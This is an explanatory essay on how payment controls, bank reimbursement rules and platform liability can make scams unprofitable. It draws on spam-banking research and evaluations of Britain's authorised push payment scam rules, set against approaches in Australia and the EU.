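Filters and baiters try to stop a scam before the victim pays. A scam that gets past them still has to end in a payment, so banks, card networks and cryptocurrency companies can intervene no matter how cheap conversation becomes.

In the profit condition, r(qV − c2 − a) > c1, stopping half of all payments halves qV, the average income from a reply, whatever c2 is. The month-long romance scam takes in $20 per reply and spends 54 cents on AI and $5 on accounts. Making the AI agent free would raise profit per reply by 54 cents, while stopping half the payments would reduce it by $10.

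| Scheme | Most the attacker can pay per first message | The same with half of payments stopped | Share of payments defenders must stop to end all profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery-fee scam | 1.8 cents | 0.4 cents | 64% |
| Month-long romance | 14.5 cents | 4.5 cents | 72% |
| Month-long investment scam | 44.5 cents | 19.5 cents | 89% |

The last column assumes that first messages are free. When they cost something, defenders can stop fewer payments and still make the scam unprofitable.

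But a victim who still trusts the scammer may try to pay another way. If defenders block half of all payments and half of the blocked victims then find another way to pay, the scammer loses only a quarter of their income.

### The banks behind spam

Shops that advertised through spam could replace almost everything except their banks. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected almost a billion web links from spam over three months of 2010. They worked out which affiliate programme ran each shop and bought goods from the main programmes. Their card issuer then told them which bank had received the money.

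Payments for the 76 traceable purchases went to only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for the goods advertised in over 95% of the spam. That figure measures advertising rather than sales, and it assumes that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which the purchases almost always confirmed.

A spammer could buy a new domain name for under $1 and rent a web server for $30 a month. But opening a new bank account for card payments took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues found no provider that would open one in less than five days. They suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks that served spammers.

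Card networks soon tried something similar. A drug or software company would buy a counterfeit of its own product and complain to Visa, which identified the seller's bank and threatened it with fines. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years. The researchers attempted 676 purchases, completed 429, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In nearly every case, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

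The table shows what happened the next time the researchers tried to buy from a programme that had lost an account.

| Next purchase | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced programmes to change banks. They hardly changed the share that stopped selling to the researchers, and some of those that stopped may only have learned to recognise test purchases. But changing banks was expensive. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's income for three to six months to cover refunds, and a programme that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million. The test purchase that led to such a loss cost a few tens of dollars.

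The campaign against counterfeit software did the most damage, because one large manufacturer pursued every programme and every new account the programmes opened. One participant wrote on a Russian-language forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for such software. A week later, the same person reported that all the programmes had closed, but two had survived by removing the manufacturer's products, which left it no grounds to complain.

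Pharmacies held out longer. Some demanded photo identification to keep out test buyers, but this also drove away customers, and one advertiser said that only about 10% of orders now went through. Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. Attempts to switch to Bitcoin or PayPal failed.

### Why scams are harder to cut off

A cardholder can dispute a payment for months after making it, and if the merchant has vanished, the merchant's bank has to cover the refund. The banks that served spammers therefore risked losing their own money. But a bank transfer can arrive within seconds, and a money mule can pass it on before the victim has doubts. In Britain, the victims' banks recovered only 16% of the money in claims that qualified for reimbursement, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR)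 commissioned.

A pharmacy also needed an account that could take payments from thousands of customers, whereas a scammer can give each victim a different money mule's account. Scam baiters can uncover these accounts, much as test purchases uncovered the pharmacies' banks, but closing a mule's account interrupts far fewer payments than closing a pharmacy's.

Cryptocurrency removes the receiving bank. It didn't work for the software sellers in 2012 because few of their customers knew how to use it and the rest had little reason to learn. But a scam victim has a supposed partner or adviser who will patiently explain how to open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange. An AI agent can provide that help for cents, which makes it easier to move victims to payment methods with weaker controls.

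Banks still have some control over cryptocurrency payments, because the victim usually has to buy the cryptocurrency with money from a bank. Scammers often use stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze them at a particular address. In November 2023, Tether froze about $225 million that American investigators had linked to a Southeast Asian romance and investment scam network. Freezing works only if investigators find the address before the scammer exchanges the tokens for cash or a currency without an issuer, such as Bitcoin.

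### Delays, name checks and mule detection

British banks use several controls against authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a scammer persuades the victim to send the money. Frontier Economics collected data from 23 payment firms, including banks and other companies that hold accounts, but could not measure the effect of each control separately.

Delaying a risky payment gives staff time to speak to the customer, which the firms called "breaking the spell". But the scammer can also keep talking to the victim during the delay, and using an AI agent to do this costs almost nothing. One firm introduced delays along with better detection software and clearer warnings, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. This is encouraging, though the forecast may have been too high.

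Banks use name checks to tell customers whether the name they entered matches the account. Britain's largest banking groups introduced them from 2020, covering about 90% of transactions, but consumers lost £460 million to authorised push payment (APP) scams in 2023. A name check can reveal that an account doesn't belong to the company the victim meant to pay, but not that a correctly named account holder is a money mule.

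Firms look for mules by checking for accounts that behave unusually, such as those that receive money from strangers and send it straight on. The five firms whose accounts had received the most scam money, relative to all incoming payments, cut that rate by 52 to 94% after 2023. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. Some of this difference would have appeared anyway, because firms with an unusually bad year tend to have a more normal one later, but that can't explain why the total across all firms also fell.

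Banks are better at stopping payments that a criminal makes without the customer's consent. In the first half of 2025, they stopped 70p of every pound of attempted unauthorised fraud, according to a fraud-detection specialist quoted by UK Finance. Stopping APP scams at the same rate would make the delivery-fee scam unprofitable and leave the romance scam with almost no profit. But in an APP scam, the real customer passes every identity check and wants the payment to go through.

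### Three ways to assign the loss

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's firm and the firm that received the money each pay half. The victim's firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse claims from customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable. The rules don't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a person's own accounts.

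When firms reimburse a victim, the scammer still keeps the money, so reimbursement lowers V only if it leads firms to stop more payments. Before the new rules, many large banks reimbursed customers under a voluntary code, but firms that received stolen money generally paid nothing. The new rules gave every firm a financial reason to look for mules among its own customers. One bank told Frontier Economics that it would have put off major work on mule accounts without the rules.

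Australia and the European Union have chosen narrower duties to reimburse but extend liability to online platforms.

| | Britain | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Mandatory reimbursement | Scams Prevention Framework | Payment Services Regulation |
| When victims can recover money | In most cases | When a company has failed in its duty to prevent or respond to scams | When the scammer posed as the victim's bank, or the bank lacked required safeguards |
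| Who pays | The sending and receiving firms, half each | The bank, telecoms company or platform at fault | The bank, which can claim from a platform that failed to remove a scam after a warning |
| Progress | In force since October 2024 | Parliament passed the law in February 2025 | Negotiators agreed the main terms in November 2025 |

Someone who sends £5,000 to a fake romantic partner's account in the same country would probably get nearly all of it back in Britain. To be reimbursed in Australia, they would have to show that a company had failed in its duties, and under the EU rules, that their bank's safeguards were inadequate. Independent Australia's *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement* argues that Australia's approach leaves many victims to bear losses that banks and regulators should have prevented. But companies have a clear reason to take precautions if doing so lets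 them avoid liability, whereas a British bank may have to pay no matter how careful it was.

Only the British rules have been in force long enough for a detailed evaluation.

### What happened in Britain

Over the first 18 months, firms reimbursed £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, according to the PSR (2026). When Frontier Economics included losses outside the rules, the rate was 65%, up from 54% before. This broader rate ranged from 21% at one firm to 94% at another, partly because firms record claims differently.

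The monthly value of APP scams also fell, by about 21% in the year after the rules took effect compared with 2023, or £73 million a year. If stopped payments accounted for the whole of a similar fall, the romance scammer's profit would drop from about $14.50 to $10.30 per reply. That is a serious loss, but the scam would still be well worth running.

This seems to conflict with UK Finance data, reported by Payment Expert, in which APP losses rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. But UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the payment was made. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims UK Finance counted in 2025 probably concern payments made before the new rules.

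To make the comparison fair, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months. Its estimate therefore covers quick scams much better than long investment and romance scams, where an AI agent saves the most labour. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in purchase scams and other low-value types. Cheap AI conversation could explain this rise, but so could scammers splitting one payment into several.

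The British rules applied to every firm at once, so no group of firms was left out for comparison. Ireland, which has no general duty to reimburse, is a weak substitute. APP scams there rose from 35% of payment fraud by value in 2024 to over 45%, or €74.8 million, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*, but that share would also rise if card fraud fell. The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026) reports that over 10% of people said they had been victims of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019. That increase began long before the British rules, so it doesn't measure their effect.

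### Careless customers, false claims and blocked payments

Critics feared that people who expect a refund would take less care. Firms rejected about 3% of claims for carelessness, and the PSR sees no sign of people becoming significantly less cautious. This is weak evidence, because firms told Frontier Economics that carelessness was hard to prove. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rules in January 2025, which is a better reason to doubt that the rules changed people's behaviour. People may become less careful as more of them learn about the refunds.

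False claims also look rare. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value because they concluded that the customer had invented the scam. The true share of false claims is probably higher, since a few firms suspected an increase they couldn't prove.

Blocked payments are a more serious concern because scams make up a small share of the money people send. After the rules took effect, APP scams took £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers. If a new check stopped 70% of that money but also delayed 0.5% of honest payments by value, it would delay about £62 in honest payments for every £1 it saved. That may be acceptable if the delay is short, but not if everyone whose payment is flagged has their account frozen.

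Frontier Economics found little evidence of widespread harm to honest customers, but did not estimate the cost of delays. It estimated that the policy cost firms £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and administration. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in scams leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Before the rules began, the regulator had estimated that delays would cost consumers another £6 million to £25 million. Including that cost, the result ranges from a net loss of £8 million to a net benefit of £23 million.

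### Where the scams went

Fraud moving to payments abroad, which the British rules don't cover, could change the result more than any of these costs. APP losses on those payments were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rules caused the whole increase, it offset just over half of the £73 million reduction. Frontier Economics also estimated that losses from slow-to-report scams might have fallen by £18 million. With both adjustments, the policy's annual effect ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain.

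The firm still considers a net benefit likely, because scams would probably have increased without the rules. That is plausible because AI lowers the cost of conversation, but nobody has measured the increase that the rules may have prevented.

Losses from scams that send money to cryptocurrency exchanges rose by a larger amount, from about £59 million to £153 million over the same two years. The rules probably caused only part of this rise, since it began in early 2023. British data also can't show whether scammers turned to victims in other countries, which is easier for an AI agent that speaks the victims' language.

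### Making platforms share the cost

British banks object that they pay for scams that begin elsewhere. Scams that start on online platforms account for about 69% of cases and 30% of losses, and those that start with calls and texts account for another 12% of cases and 31% of losses. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls for tougher duties on the largest platforms. Banks would benefit if others shared the cost, but their argument is sound because a platform can remove a fake advertisement before it reaches thousands of people, while a bank has to identify each fraudulent payment separately.

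Liability would also make scam advertising less profitable for platforms. The leaked call-centre network spent $1,000 on advertising for each depositor, from whom it expected to take $14,000. Even if a platform received the whole $1,000, it would lose money once it had to repay more than about 7% of the victim's losses. Charging suspected scammers more for advertising, by contrast, lets the platform keep the revenue.

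The EU rules create a weaker incentive because a platform becomes liable only if it leaves a scam online after a warning. The platform would owe nothing for a scammer who replaces advertisements faster than people report them. But a platform that must pay for every scam it misses may turn away small businesses and new users it can't easily check.

Britain has not made platforms share the cost of reimbursement. The PSR says technology and telecoms companies must help because criminals are adapting. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a report on the platforms scammers use and a consultation on collecting this data every year, both for December 2026. Decisions on changes to the rules are due in May 2027.

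### Harms without a payment

Stalkers and propagandists usually don't ask their targets for money, so banks have no payment to stop, and reimbursement can't undo a threat or a changed vote.

Payment controls can still work against people who sell such harm as a service. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) studied businesses that knock websites offline for a fee and found that disrupting their payments could limit their activity. The same approach might have hindered the teenager who sold hoax emergency calls for $50. It does little against a harasser who runs an open-weight model at home and needs to buy only a few accounts.
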